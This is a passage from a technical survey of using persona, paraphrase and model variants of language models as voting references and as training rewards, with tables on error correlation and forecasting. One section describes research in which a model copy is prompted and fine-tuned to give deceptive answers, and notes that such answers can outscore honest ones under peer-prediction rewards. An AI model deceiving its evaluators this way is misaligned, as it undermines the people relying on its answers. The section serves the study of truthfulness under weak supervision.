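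| gpt-oss-20b | Practitioners | 57.3% | 60.2% | 0.21 |
| | Lay readers | 56.8% | 59.1% | 0.24 |

The practitioners' errors were less correlated in all three models, but on Gemma their vote was slightly worse. One lay persona on Gemma, an eighth-grader described as a middling student, matched the vote of all 31. Correlations were lowest for gpt-oss-20b, the least accurate model, whose individual answers were only a little better than guessing.

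These correlations are far below the 0.9 that Fortuna and Bertalanič found for Fermi estimates, so it is tempting to credit the personas. The study reports no comparison with 31 runs of a neutral prompt, but it did run every persona ten times on each item, and those repeats help to fill the gap. On average, a persona gave its own most common answer in 83% of runs on Qwen, 92% on Gemma and 72% on gpt-oss-20b. Those figures set a minimum for how often two runs of the same persona disagree, and the accuracies and correlations in the table imply how often two different personas disagree:

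| Model | Same persona, run twice | Two lay readers | Two practitioners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | at least 19% | 25% | 27% |
| Gemma 3 27B | at least 9% | 15% | 20% |
| gpt-oss-20b | at least 31% | 37% | 39% |

On Qwen and gpt-oss-20b, most of the disagreement between personas would have appeared if a single persona had answered twice. The persona could have had its largest effect on Gemma's practitioners, but theirs was the group whose vote did not benefit. The measurements do show that personas with a definite way of reading differ more than personas with only an occupation. The published votes are not enough to tell whether the 31 personas did better than 31 ordinary samples would have.

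### Changing who the persona is, and leaving it out

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CHOIR*, found that even swapping a pronoun in a persona's description could change the model's reasoning and which questions it got right. Their method varies a persona's gender, race, religion, disability and age, and combines the variants while the model is writing its answer, balancing where they agree against where they diverge. They report accuracy gains of 15.1% on average and up to 20.1% for individual groups.

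Peer references need to differ in which questions they answer correctly. But a pronoun contains no information about a mathematics problem, so the personas probably work here as paraphrases and new seeds do, by changing a choice that the model was already close to making differently. Gains in accuracy can't show whether the personas do more than this. Testing that would take error correlations and a control that combines the same number of runs from one unchanged persona. *CHOIR* also merges its variants into one answer as it runs, so it doesn't supply separate references to compare, even if it answers much more accurately.

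Kim, Yang and Jung (2024), in *Persona is a Double-edged Sword*, compare just two answers, one with a persona and one without. Their method, Jekyll & Hyde, first asks the model which expert would suit the question and uses that expert as the persona. The model then judges which answer is better, seeing the two in both orders, and the procedure repeats until both verdicts match or it runs out of attempts.

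The paper includes what most work on personas lacks, a count of how often the two answers were right or wrong together. The table shows this for a set of 254 algebra questions and for a set of puzzles about whether a coin is still heads up after several people may have turned it over. The last row is calculated from the others:

| | Algebra | Coin puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 37.4% | 73.4% |
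| Only the neutral answer right | 13.8% | 18.0% |
| Only the persona answer right | 15.7% | 4.0% |
| Both wrong | 33.1% | 4.6% |
| Error correlation | 0.41 | 0.23 |

The coin puzzles have yes/no answers, so the table also shows how much more accurate an answer is when both prompts agree on it. The neutral prompt alone was right 91.4% of the time. When the persona gave the same answer, this rose to 94.1%. A source with the persona's accuracy and independent errors would have raised it to 97.3%, so the persona supplied a bit under half of the possible gain. That is one of the better results for a variant in this literature, but there is no baseline of two neutral answers to the same puzzle, which might have been similarly correlated.

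For the complete method, Kim, Yang and Jung did make a comparison with resampling. They matched it against votes among repeated neutral answers and among repeated persona answers, using a similar or larger number of runs:

| Model | Task | Neutral vote | Persona vote | Jekyll & Hyde |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Algebra | 70.9% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| GPT-4 | Tracking swapped objects | 46.0% | 59.2% | 61.7% |
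| GPT-3.5 | Algebra | 66.1% | 66.5% | 68.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Tracking swapped objects | 34.0% | 33.7% | 42.2% |

Jekyll & Hyde won all four comparisons with about four model calls per question, against four to six for the votes. This is the strongest evidence that adding a persona can help more than using a similar number of calls to draw more samples. But it doesn't show whether the persona or the judge caused the improvement. The votes used no judge, and a model that can pick the better of two solutions would also improve on a vote among neutral answers. Having the same judge choose between two neutral answers would separate the two effects.

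The paper's headline gain is less informative. For GPT-4, the method beat the neutral prompt by about 10 points on average across twelve datasets, but about six of those points came from one exercise, joining the last letters of words. The neutral prompt scored 19.8% on it and the persona scored 92.8%. A gap that wide more likely means that the neutral prompt failed to get the model to work through the letters than that the task needed another point of view. The method beat the persona alone by 1.5 points. With the smaller Llama 3 model, the persona did worse than the neutral prompt on 7 of the 12 datasets.

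### When there is no single right answer

An algebra question has a correct answer, so a persona that gives a different one is wrong. Comparing stories is less clear-cut, because two stories can be alike in plot but not in theme, and a reader may reasonably care more about either. The human annotators who supplied the answer key agreed only weakly, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.33.

The Feminist Literary Critic scored lowest of the 31 personas, answering correctly 63.6% of the time across the three models. *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* found that personas of every kind tended to score lower when their explanations used the vocabulary of feminist criticism. Attention to gender may have distracted them from what makes two stories alike, or it may have produced sound readings that the answer key leaves out. If the readings were sound, part of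 what the study counted as weakly correlated error was legitimate difference of opinion.

A developer might want that difference. For example, a service that summarizes reactions to a planning proposal should report that shopkeepers and cyclists see it differently, which a majority vote would hide. For such uses, the personas should express the range of views that real people hold, with each view matched to the group that holds it. This matters more than whether their errors are independent.

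The story personas had a narrower range than the annotators. When each persona's ten runs counted as one vote, agreement between personas was 0.73 on Qwen, 0.72 on Gemma and 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b. (Merging ten runs into one vote removes random variation and so raises agreement, which makes the comparison with 0.33 somewhat unfair to the models.)

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) examined how much individual variation personas reproduce, using survey answers from four public datasets. It split each person's answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. If people on average rate a policy at 60 out of 100 and one respondent rates it at 75, the deviation is 15. A model can look accurate just by predicting 60 for everyone. In all four datasets, predicting that each person would give the average of the other people's answers was more accurate than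 the model's predictions from personas.

In one dataset, about 2,000 people answered the same questions twice, around four weeks apart, so Ahn and colleagues could separate lasting differences from passing ones. Noise that changed between the two occasions made up 38.8% of the variance in deviations. Another 6.4% came from some people giving higher answers in general. The remaining 54.8% was stable and specific to particular questions, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes cilantro.

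This last part is the human counterpart of $d_{jk}$, the term a persona must supply to differ from other personas on particular items. The model recovered about a tenth of it, even though the personas contained long records of each person's earlier survey answers. It recovered more on questions about which policies people supported, and almost nothing on the rest.

More detailed personas helped only slightly. In another of the datasets, the model could predict 0.1% of the variance in deviations with an empty persona, 2.2% with demographic details and 4.4% with the full record. Step-by-step reasoning, a higher temperature and other models didn't improve on that. A simple regression on the same records predicted 9.0%, but unlike the model, it learned from other people's answers to each question.

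A persona whose errors were independent could serve as a peer reference even if it failed to imitate any particular person. But the personas' predictions also varied too little. For a typical question, their standard deviation was 49% to 63% of the human one in three datasets, and about equal to it only in the fourth, a political survey. This lack of variety counts against a panel of personas whether it is meant to check answers or to represent people.

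Widening the spread of answers also doesn't make a panel more representative. Ahn and colleagues examined several fine-tuned models, including one trained on people's earlier answers. That model's spread rose from 63% of the human level to 93%, but its recovery of the differences specific to each question fell by more than half. The simulated people disagreed about as much as real people do, but on the wrong questions. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of those differences, so a developer who needs the views of particular people still has to ask them.

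## What accurate crowds of models do and do not show

A crowd of language models can forecast about as well as a crowd of people, but this doesn't show that its members make different mistakes, which is the usual explanation for the accuracy of human crowds. Suppose ten forecasters give identical probabilities, with a mean squared error of 0.16. Averaging their forecasts leaves the error at 0.16. Ten other forecasters have a mean squared error of 0.25, but they disagree enough that averaging reduces the error by 0.09, also to 0.16. The two crowds are equally accurate, but only in the second could one member expose another's mistake. The simulated euro-area economists were close to the first kind, because they hardly disagreed, yet their median was about as accurate as the human panel's.

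It is more useful to know how much a crowd improves on its members, and how much larger that improvement would be if their errors were independent.

### Twelve models against 925 people

The term "silicon crowd" comes from an experiment that Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues ran from October 2023 to January 2024 and reported in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024). They took 31 yes/no questions from a forecasting tournament on Metaculus, such as whether Bitcoin would reach \$40,000 by the new year. They put each question to twelve models within two days of its opening, so no model could have learned the answer in training. The models ranged from GPT-4 and Claude 2 to small open models with 7 billion parameters. Each model answered three times, and the crowd's forecast was the median of all the answers. The human crowd's forecast was the median in the tournament, which had 925 participants.

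The study used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The models' crowd scored 0.20 and the human crowd 0.19, a difference easily explained by chance. But with 31 questions, the test could rule out only differences larger than about 0.08, which is more than the models' 0.05 lead over always answering 50%.

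The result mattered at the time because an earlier test had found GPT-4 alone no better than always answering 50%. But in this experiment GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, ahead of both crowds. The twelve models' scores average about 0.23, so the crowd did better than its average member but worse than GPT-4. GPT-4's lead may have been luck, since the only significant differences between models involved the worst one. The models also leaned towards "yes", with an average forecast of 57% when 45% of the events happened. Taking the median cannot remove a lean that most of the models share.

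None of this is evidence that twelve personas of one model would be accurate. Every model in the experiment received the same prompt, which told it to answer as a "superforecaster" with a strong record. The experiment therefore varied the weights and kept the persona fixed, while a panel of personas does the reverse. Schoenegger and colleagues also don't report how correlated the models' errors were, so the study does not show how independent even the twelve models were.

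### How much different models share

Later studies measured this, and their results offer a useful comparison for variants of one model. If another developer's model makes many of the same mistakes as the first model, a second persona of the first model is unlikely to do much better.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 Metaculus questions that had already resolved. The errors of each pair of models correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. The mean was 0.78 after excluding questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the three models behave like one oracle with some noise, and contrasts their correlations with those of 0.1 to 0.3 reported elsewhere for human forecasters.

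That conclusion is too strong for the statistic. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for both models, so it pushes both errors in the same direction. If two forecasters picked unrelated random probabilities with a standard deviation of 20 points, on questions where half of the events happen, their errors would still correlate at 0.86. A fairer test would compute the correlation separately for events that happened and events that did not. The better evidence of a shared mistake in Spiro's data is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average.

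The panel of nine judges that Kohli assembled from seven model families does not have this problem, because each verdict is simply right or wrong. On his main task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the nine were worth 2.2 independent votes. The table compares the majority's accuracy with that of the best single judge and of the simulated panel with independent errors:

| Task | Majority of nine | Best judge | Simulated independent panel |
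|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a sentence follows, first set | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Whether a sentence follows, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Which explanation is likelier | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Which response is better | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

A developer without labels could not have known which judge was best, so the second column is not quite a fair comparison. The third column is more informative. Even when all nine judges agreed on the main task, they were wrong 9% of the time. Using judges from different companies did little to help. Pairs from the same family had only slightly more correlated errors than pairs from different families, and the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from two companies.

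Aitchison and colleagues asked which models a developer should combine when limited to five forecasts per question. For each of 113 questions, they had three forecasts from each of five models, and they scored every possible combination of five forecasts. The best combination had two forecasts from a version of gpt-oss-120b fine-tuned for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

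Each model made only three forecasts, so no team of five could come from a single model, and this result can't show that one-model crowds are worse. A second, more relevant analysis covered every possible mix of weights across three models, including all the weight on one. The best mix used all three. On a scale where answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, mixing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two. Adding the fine-tuned model gained about 2.7 points. Part of the advantage may come from averaging more forecasts, since a three-model mix uses nine and a single model uses three. Aitchison and colleagues also chose and scored the mixes on the same questions and gave no confidence intervals.

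Their most interesting finding is that removing Grok 4, which was only third in accuracy, lowered the best team's score by 1.7 points. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could nearly replace the other. A developer choosing a second source by accuracy alone would have missed Grok 4's contribution.

In the Fermi study, errors correlated at 0.59 between draws from two different models, compared with about 0.9 between two draws from one model. Using different models therefore adds some independence, but it only raises the effective number of independent draws in a set of thirty from 1.1 to 1.65.

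Fortuna and Bertalanič then mixed five models of similar accuracy in one team. The mixed team's error was 6.6% lower than the average for teams made of copies of just one of the five, but not significantly different from the error of the best of those teams. They also scored all 4,928 mixtures of two to five of their fifteen models, and none was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model.

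Among the five-model mixtures, a mixture's error had a correlation of 0.98 with its members' average error, but only −0.10 with how correlated the members' errors were. The models differed a good deal in accuracy, which would hide a modest benefit from independence. But crowds are normally assembled from models that differ in this way, so a crowd's accuracy mostly reflects how accurate its members are.

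### Crowds drawn from one model

The best case for a one-model crowd comes from forecasting. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater that by default runs OpenAI's o3 model several times on each question. Each run searches the news separately and gives a probability. On 498 questions from a public benchmark, averaging ten runs improved the Brier score from 0.1182 for a single run to 0.1140. Alur and colleagues regard such averaging as essential.

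Averaging was certain to improve the score, however, because it always reduces squared error by the variance among the runs. A gain of 0.0042 means that runs typically differed from their average by about 6.5 percentage points. If ten runs gain 0.0042, an unlimited number would gain about 0.0047, for a score of 0.1135. Ten runs therefore achieve nine tenths of the possible gain from averaging, and about 96% of the original squared error remains, some of it unavoidable.

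The complete system scored 0.1076, statistically indistinguishable from a panel of human superforecasters at 0.1110. Only part of this accuracy came from combining ten runs, which improved the score from 0.1182 for a single run to 0.1140. The further improvement to 0.1076 came from a supervising model, which ran more searches, and a statistical correction that made cautious forecasts more extreme.

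Estimation problems supply much larger gains. Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025), in *Probing LLM World Models*, asked ten models questions such as how many marbles fit in a measuring cup. Each model reasoned step by step thirty times at temperature 1, and the median of the thirty estimates was the crowd's answer. The alternative was one answer at temperature 0. The error is the distance from the truth divided by the truth, so 1.00 means being off by 100%:

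| Model | One answer | Median of thirty |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 29.16 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.55 | 0.49 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.82 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4 | 1.04 | 1.00 |

The median answer of a group of people scored 0.57, so two of these models did better than a human crowd. This is a success for repeated sampling, but the error measure exaggerates it. An estimate a thousand times too high has an error of 999, while one a thousand times too low has an error of just under 1. A few absurdly high answers therefore dominate the first column, and taking the median discards them. Thirty samples of GPT-4 scored 1.00, the same score as answering "zero" to every question.

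The median model in the Fermi study gained only 2.1% from thirty draws on these same container questions, with errors measured in orders of magnitude. The two results are compatible because Chuang and colleagues' weaker models sometimes gave wild answers, residual error that a median could remove, while GPT-4 was wrong in much the same way each time.

Chuang and colleagues also had the models predict Kamala Harris's share of the 2024 presidential vote in each state. The median was again the best way to combine the samples, but it still favoured the Democrats overall.

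### Different evidence for each copy

Each of the AIA Forecaster's ten runs chose its own searches and could follow up on what it found, so the runs were more than repeated draws from one prompt. Alur and colleagues note that the search paths could diverge significantly. Some of the disagreement between runs may therefore come from different evidence, and some from sampling alone. The gain of 0.0042 combines both effects.

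Aitchison and colleagues, by contrast, did the research beforehand and put the results into fixed prompts. Repeated forecasts from one model therefore probably used the same material, which may be one reason they were so alike. The studies can't be compared directly because their models and questions differ too much.

Evidence is likely to matter more than instructions because a document can contain a fact that the weights lack, and its mistakes can be unrelated to the model's. Instructions and personas add no knowledge, so if everything the model knows about a question supports a wrong answer, they can only select from the same misleading information.

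Take an invented model whose belief about each quantity has an error with variance 0.9. Give it documents that are no more reliable than it is, also with an error variance of 0.9, and suppose that its answer lies halfway between its own belief and the document. If all these errors are unrelated and sampling noise is ignored, a copy's expected squared error is 0.9/4 from the belief plus 0.9/4 from the document:

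| What the copies read | One copy | Average of ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| All the same document | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| A different document each | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Giving every copy the same document makes each one more accurate, but their errors correlate at 1, so the copies can't correct one another. Giving each copy a separate document makes it just as accurate as sharing one does, and lowers the correlation to 0.5. Averaging can then remove most of the error that comes from the documents, but the error that comes from the model's own belief (0.225) remains however many copies there are.

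The example depends on the documents being independent. Ten news stories based on one agency report add no more evidence than Wittgenstein's extra copies of the same newspaper. Older documents may also have been in the training data, in which case they could be the source of the model's mistake. Documents written after training are safer, and a forecasting system needs them anyway.

Search certainly made the AIA Forecaster more accurate. Without it the system scored 0.1230 on the benchmark, compared with 0.1140 with search, so the evidence was worth about twice as much as averaging the ten runs. (Searching for past events can turn up their outcomes, but assuming the worst about every suspicious question changed the score by about half a percent.)

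Alur and colleagues first had a supervising model read all ten runs and produce its own forecast, which scored 0.1168, worse than the plain mean. They then let the supervisor identify points on which the runs disagreed and search for facts to settle them, and the score improved to 0.1125. The new evidence is the natural explanation, but the second supervisor's forecast also replaced the mean only when the supervisor was highly confident, while the first had no such fallback.

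An outside source can improve a forecast even when it is less accurate than that forecast. On a harder set of questions from a betting market, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.126 and the market price 0.111 (lower is better), but a weighted combination scored 0.106. Combining forecasts also helped in a second experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, where GPT-4 alone scored 0.17 and a simple average of its forecast and the human crowd's scored 0.13. When they showed GPT-4 the human forecast and let it revise its own, it scored 0.14.

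Still, none of these comparisons isolates the effect of giving copies different evidence. A direct test would collect ten documents for each question and run ten copies of a model under two conditions. In the first, each copy would read a different document. In the second, all ten would read the same document, and the run would be repeated for each document. Individual answers would then be equally well informed in both conditions, and any difference between the two averages would come from variety in the evidence. Fortuna and Bertalanič suggest retrieving facts specific to each question as an untested way to reduce the shared error. They did try adding a fixed list of reference values to a calculator, but a general list seldom contains the fact that a particular question needs, and the estimates were worse than with the calculator alone.

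### A second guess from the same source

Psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler reported in 2008 that averaging two guesses from one person improves accuracy, but less than averaging guesses from two people. In 2009 Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig found that the gain is larger if the person assumes the first guess was wrong and reconsiders from a different premise. Fortuna and Bertalanič liken repeated draws from a model to the first experiment and varied prompts to the second.

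Sampling a model again is only partly like asking a person to guess again. The person may have remembered something in the meantime, but a new draw starts from the same weights and prompt, with no memory of the first, so the model cannot deliberately try something else.

One apparent solution is to ask for several guesses in a single answer, so that each can take account of the earlier ones. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested such prompts in autumn 2026 on models including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each model had to give five estimates and weight each by how likely it was to be right, and a program computed the weighted average.

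In one example, the model was asked how likely it is that Tomasz, a man who spends his weekends watching birds, both drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. It answered 2% when asked directly. When asked for five estimates, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%. The five estimates seem more like one opinion with a margin of error than the separate opinions of a small crowd.

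Jhang preregistered 45 tests, some measuring a bias in the ordinary answers and others comparing the two formats. Eleven showed an effect in a definite direction, but only one effect was clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had set as worth caring about. In that test, gpt-oss-120b was told that an event had happened and then asked how probable the event was, and the five-estimate format made its answers worse, moving them about 10 points further from 100%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 improved by about 4 points on the same test, below the minimum of 5.

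A follow-up found that asking the model for weights raised three measures of error by 2 to 4 percentage points. Using those weights instead of a plain average changed the same measures by less than 0.1 point.

These experiments do not fully test Herzog and Hertwig's idea. The prompt asked for five estimates without telling the model to assume that the first was wrong, and a model that has just written "2%" has that number in its context when it writes the next estimate. Unlike separate draws, five estimates from one answer are not independent even given the item, which disqualifies them as a peer reference in any case.

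### When the copies talk

If copies of a model can read one another's reasoning, one might notice a mistake the others missed. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, compared discussion among copies with discussion among different models. They used three small models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. In each group of three, the members first answered alone, then exchanged short messages until they agreed or had completed ten rounds.

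The first task was to estimate the number of plastic disks in a jar from a photograph. In the mixed groups, the agreed answer had a squared error (on a logarithmic scale) 16% lower than that of the average of the members' first answers. Groups of three copies of one model showed no measurable gain, whichever of the three models they used. The second task was to rate papers submitted to a machine learning conference, half of them accepted for a talk and half rejected. Discussion again improved the mixed groups' ratings but did not significantly improve the copies' ratings, though the comparison covered only 20 papers.

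Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues conclude that diversity contributes to the improvement. It may, but the mixed groups also contained models of unequal ability. Gemini was the most accurate at counting disks, and its answers alone beat the mixed groups' consensus. Claude's answers alone did the same on the papers. If weaker members moved towards the strongest one during discussion, the group would improve in the same way even if its members' errors were not independent. This could not happen with three copies of one model, because none is stronger than the others.

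The Fermi study shows in more detail how discussion affects copies of a model. Teams of five copies gave estimates, read one another's answers and revised twice. The typical spread within a team fell by 93%. For 12 of the 15 models, at least three of the five copies gave exactly the same final number on at least half of the questions. The standard deviation of their shared error across questions was 2.64 orders of magnitude both before and after the debate, and the teams' overall error fell by less than 1%.

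The copies could make even that small gain without the discussion. In a second set of runs, Fortuna and Bertalanič let each copy revise after seeing only its own previous answer, and the error fell at least as much. A software fault had shown some copies the wrong numbers for their teammates' answers, but the result was the same when the affected teams were left out.

A developer who compares answers after a debate would therefore see near-unanimous agreement from copies that were almost as wrong as before. Agreement between copies is weak evidence of correctness even before a debate, and it is close to worthless afterward. A developer who still wants to use copies as references should record each copy's answer before it sees any of the others.

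## Using agreement between variants as a training reward

Premise 3 was that a reference good enough for voting is good enough to train against. That depends first on what the reward reinforces on each question.

### What the reward pays for

The simplest agreement reward is 1 when an answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. Suppose the question has a yes/no answer and the reference is right with probability $q$. A right answer matches the reference with probability $q$, and a wrong one matches it with probability $1-q$. On average, being right therefore earns more than being wrong by

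$$q - (1-q) = 2q - 1$$

A perfect reference gives a difference of 1 and a coin flip gives 0. If the reference is right less than half the time, the difference is negative and wrong answers earn more reward on average.

Suppose a reference is right 78% of the time, is equally likely to err on every question, and makes errors that are independent given the truth. On every question, a right answer then earns 0.56 more reward on average than a wrong one. This signal is weaker than a correct label would give, but more training data can make up for that because the reward favors the right answer on average for every question.

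The second reference is another draw from the model in the worked example, which is right 95% of the time on ordinary questions and 10% of the time on the misleading fifth. A right answer therefore earns 0.9 more than a wrong one on ordinary questions and 0.8 less on misleading ones. The average difference is still 0.56, so the reference's overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. Shared errors reverse the training signal on particular questions rather than just weakening it, as scattered errors do.

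Using the majority vote of nine draws as the reference makes the reversal complete, and the two differences become almost exactly +1 and −1.

On questions with many possible answers, the reward favours the right answer as long as the reference gives no single wrong answer more often.

### Where the worked example ends up

Group relative policy optimization makes answers more likely when their reward is above the average for their batch. Yang and colleagues work out what this does to a single question when the model's own majority supplies the label. Let $p$ be the probability of a right answer, $K$ the (odd) number of answers sampled, $C$ the number of them that are right and $\eta$ the learning rate. Then

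$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\, p(1-p)\; \mathbb{E}\!\left[\operatorname{sign}\!\left(C - \tfrac{K}{2}\right)\frac{\sqrt{C(K-C)}}{K}\right]$$

The sign is positive when most of the batch is right and negative when most of it is wrong. The square root is zero when the batch is unanimous, because all the rewards are then equal and the method has nothing to compare. Yang and colleagues prove that $p$ rises to 1 if it starts above one half and falls to 0 if it starts below.

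In the worked example, accuracy on ordinary questions therefore goes from 95% to 100%, and accuracy on misleading questions goes from 10% to 0%:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| One answer is right | 78% | 80% |
| Majority of nine is right | 80% | 80% |
| Two draws agree | 89% | 100% |
| Two agreeing draws are right | 82% | 80% |
| Ten draws on a misleading question include a right answer | 65% | 0% |

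After training, a single answer is as accurate as a vote among nine answers was before, so there is no need to generate all nine. But the model no longer gives any right answers to misleading questions. Before training it sometimes did, and a person or a test program could have picked them out. Without labels, the developer sees only that agreement has risen to 100%.

The weakest assumption in this calculation is that training on one question has no effect on any other. The best argument for agreement rewards depends on that assumption being false.

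### When the reference changes with the model

Variants share weights with the model being trained (the policy), so every update also changes the references. If an update makes the model more likely to answer \$96 to the original shop problem, it will probably also make that answer more likely when the problem is reworded or when the model plays a busy shop assistant.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* reports that, in a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, the output on a mathematics problem changed less than twice as much after a small training step on that problem as after a step on a different one. Training on one wording of a problem presumably affects the output on another wording at least as much as training on a different problem does.

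Agreement can therefore rise because the model is learning right answers or because its references are coming to give the same wrong ones. Ye and colleagues observed an extreme case when they trained models on 7,500 mathematics problems using rewards that the models produced themselves. Accuracy often improved at first, then fell sharply as the number of distinct final answers in each batch dropped. Eventually a model would give the same final answer to every problem in a batch, and even across batches, so its answers would agree under any seed, paraphrase or persona.

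Their remedy keeps the agreement reward but leaves the tokens of the final answer out of the update. The model can then increase its reward only by changing the reasoning that leads to the answer. This kept training stable, and average scores on nine benchmarks were 0.3 to 2.6 points higher than with ordinary majority voting, depending on the model. The remedy removes a shortcut but can't detect a shared mistake. If most of the draws reason their way to \$96, the reward still reinforces that reasoning.

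A developer could instead take the references from a frozen copy of the model. A frozen copy can't shift towards a constant answer along with the policy, but it keeps all the mistakes the model started with. In the worked example, its votes would be wrong on nearly all the misleading questions from the start of training, and training would still end at about 80%.

Frozen references also go out of date. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* trained a model on its own votes for 20 steps, then relabelled its answers using the original model's votes. These old labels were right on 33% of the problems, and labels from the current model's votes were right on 35%. But the old labels gave only 63% of the useful part of the update that correct answers would have given, while the current labels gave 98%. One form of Co-rewarding compromises between a frozen reference and the current model by using a teacher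 that changes slowly.

Training on agreement between prompts is older than these methods. In 2022, Zhou, He and colleagues trained a model to make the same prediction for each unlabelled example under differently worded prompts. A model that gave every example the same prediction would also meet this objective, so training for consistency needs some safeguard against that.

### Paying only for informative agreement

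Economists faced the same problem with human raters. If a website pays reviewers for agreeing with one another, they can all earn the full amount by calling everything excellent. Peer prediction, which dates from a 2005 paper by Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, is a family of payment rules designed so that reviewers earn the most by reporting honestly, even though nobody can check their reports.

One simple rule rewards a source for its agreement with a peer, minus the agreement expected by chance. In the worked example, two draws agree on 88.8% of questions. If half of the correct answers are yes, two unrelated sources would agree on 50%, so a draw's reward is 38.8 points. A source that always answers yes also agrees with its peer half the time, but that is the rate expected by chance, so its reward is zero.

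Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, use a more robust rule for models that judge whether a response is correct. For each pair of judges, they count how often both accept ($n_{11}$), both reject ($n_{00}$) or disagree in either direction ($n_{10}$ and $n_{01}$). They do this for two separate batches of responses and multiply the determinants of the two tables:

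$$\text{payment} = \det M_1 \cdot \det M_2, \qquad \det M = n_{11}n_{00} - n_{10}n_{01}$$

If two judges both accept four responses, both reject four and disagree on two more, once in each direction, the determinant is 4 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 15. If one judge accepts everything, the determinant is 0. A judge that reversed all its verdicts would get the same reward as an honest one, because both determinants would change sign and their product would stay the same. Chen and colleagues prove that a judge maximizes its expected reward by reporting its judgement honestly, whatever the other judges do.

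The judges in the experiments were three different models with about 7 billion parameters each. Over ten rounds, the method adjusted each judge's probability of accepting a response without changing the model's weights. On a broad academic test, the judges' majority vote reached 70.7%, against 60.0% for the best other method tested. On graduate-level science questions, it reached only 22.5%, which was also the best result but below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

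The theory assumes that the judges' opinions are independent given the truth. Chen and colleagues justify this by saying that the judges run and process their inputs separately. Running separately makes the opinions independent given the item, which is also true of two runs of one model, but the judges can still share a false belief.

The worked example shows what happens when they do. Each row of this table changes one judge's answers to the misleading questions, while its peer remains an ordinary draw. The last column is the determinant payment relative to an unchanged judge's:

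| Answers to misleading questions | Accuracy | Agreement with peer | Agreement beyond chance | Determinant payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 10% of the time, as before | 78% | 88.8% | 38.8 points | 1.00 |
| Always wrong | 76% | 90.4% | 40.4 points | 1.08 |
| Always right | 96% | 74.4% | 24.4 points | 0.40 |

A judge's reward would fall by 60% if it corrected every one of these mistakes, and would rise slightly if it made all of them every time. This is consistent with the theorem, because "truthful" in this literature means reporting what one believes. The theorem compares different ways of reporting a fixed belief, but training can change the belief.

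A better formula wouldn't solve the problem, because a reward that depends only on the models' answers can't distinguish a group that is right from a group that shares a mistake. If the correct answers to all the misleading questions were reversed while the models' answers stayed the same, the reward would stay the same too. The assumption of independence rules out a shared mistake.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, extend peer prediction to free-form answers. A third model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer $A_t$ is, both before and after it reads another participant's answer $A_s$. The second participant earns

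$$\log P(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P(A_t)$$

An informative answer should help the expert predict what others will say. The proof assumes either that everyone has the same prior expectations about the answers, or that there are many participants and experts, all from one varied population. It covers only one participant deviating from honesty at a time, not collusion.

The work of Qiu and colleagues comes closest to training with personas as references. The participants were four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one with instructions to deceive, and the expert had only 135 million parameters. Qiu and colleagues first fine-tuned the Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score, which recovered most of the lost accuracy.

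In one test, differently prompted copies of one model were useful peers, but three of the four were trying to be honest. In a separate test with a larger expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least two of the four participants were deceptive. With a smaller expert, honest answers often still scored higher. Neither test covers copies that honestly report the same false belief, which is the usual danger with variants.

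The results by subject give reason for caution, though. Average scores rose with accuracy in mathematics (correlation 0.80) but fell with it in general knowledge (correlation −0.56). Shared false beliefs could explain this pattern, although Qiu and colleagues didn't test that.

### Paraphrases, separate copies and other models

The paraphrase form of Co-rewarding uses the majority answer to the original question as the label for answers to its paraphrase, and vice versa. An answer no longer counts toward its own label, and a mistake that depends on one wording is scored against a label that doesn't repeat it. If most sampled answers to both wordings are \$96, swapping the labels changes nothing. *DE-Venus* similarly points out that the label still depends on how good and how varied the model's own answers are.

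Ye and colleagues ran this method alongside ordinary majority voting. The table gives the average score on their nine benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | Own majority | Labels exchanged with a paraphrase | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 24.0 | 32.6 | 34.7 | 35.6 |
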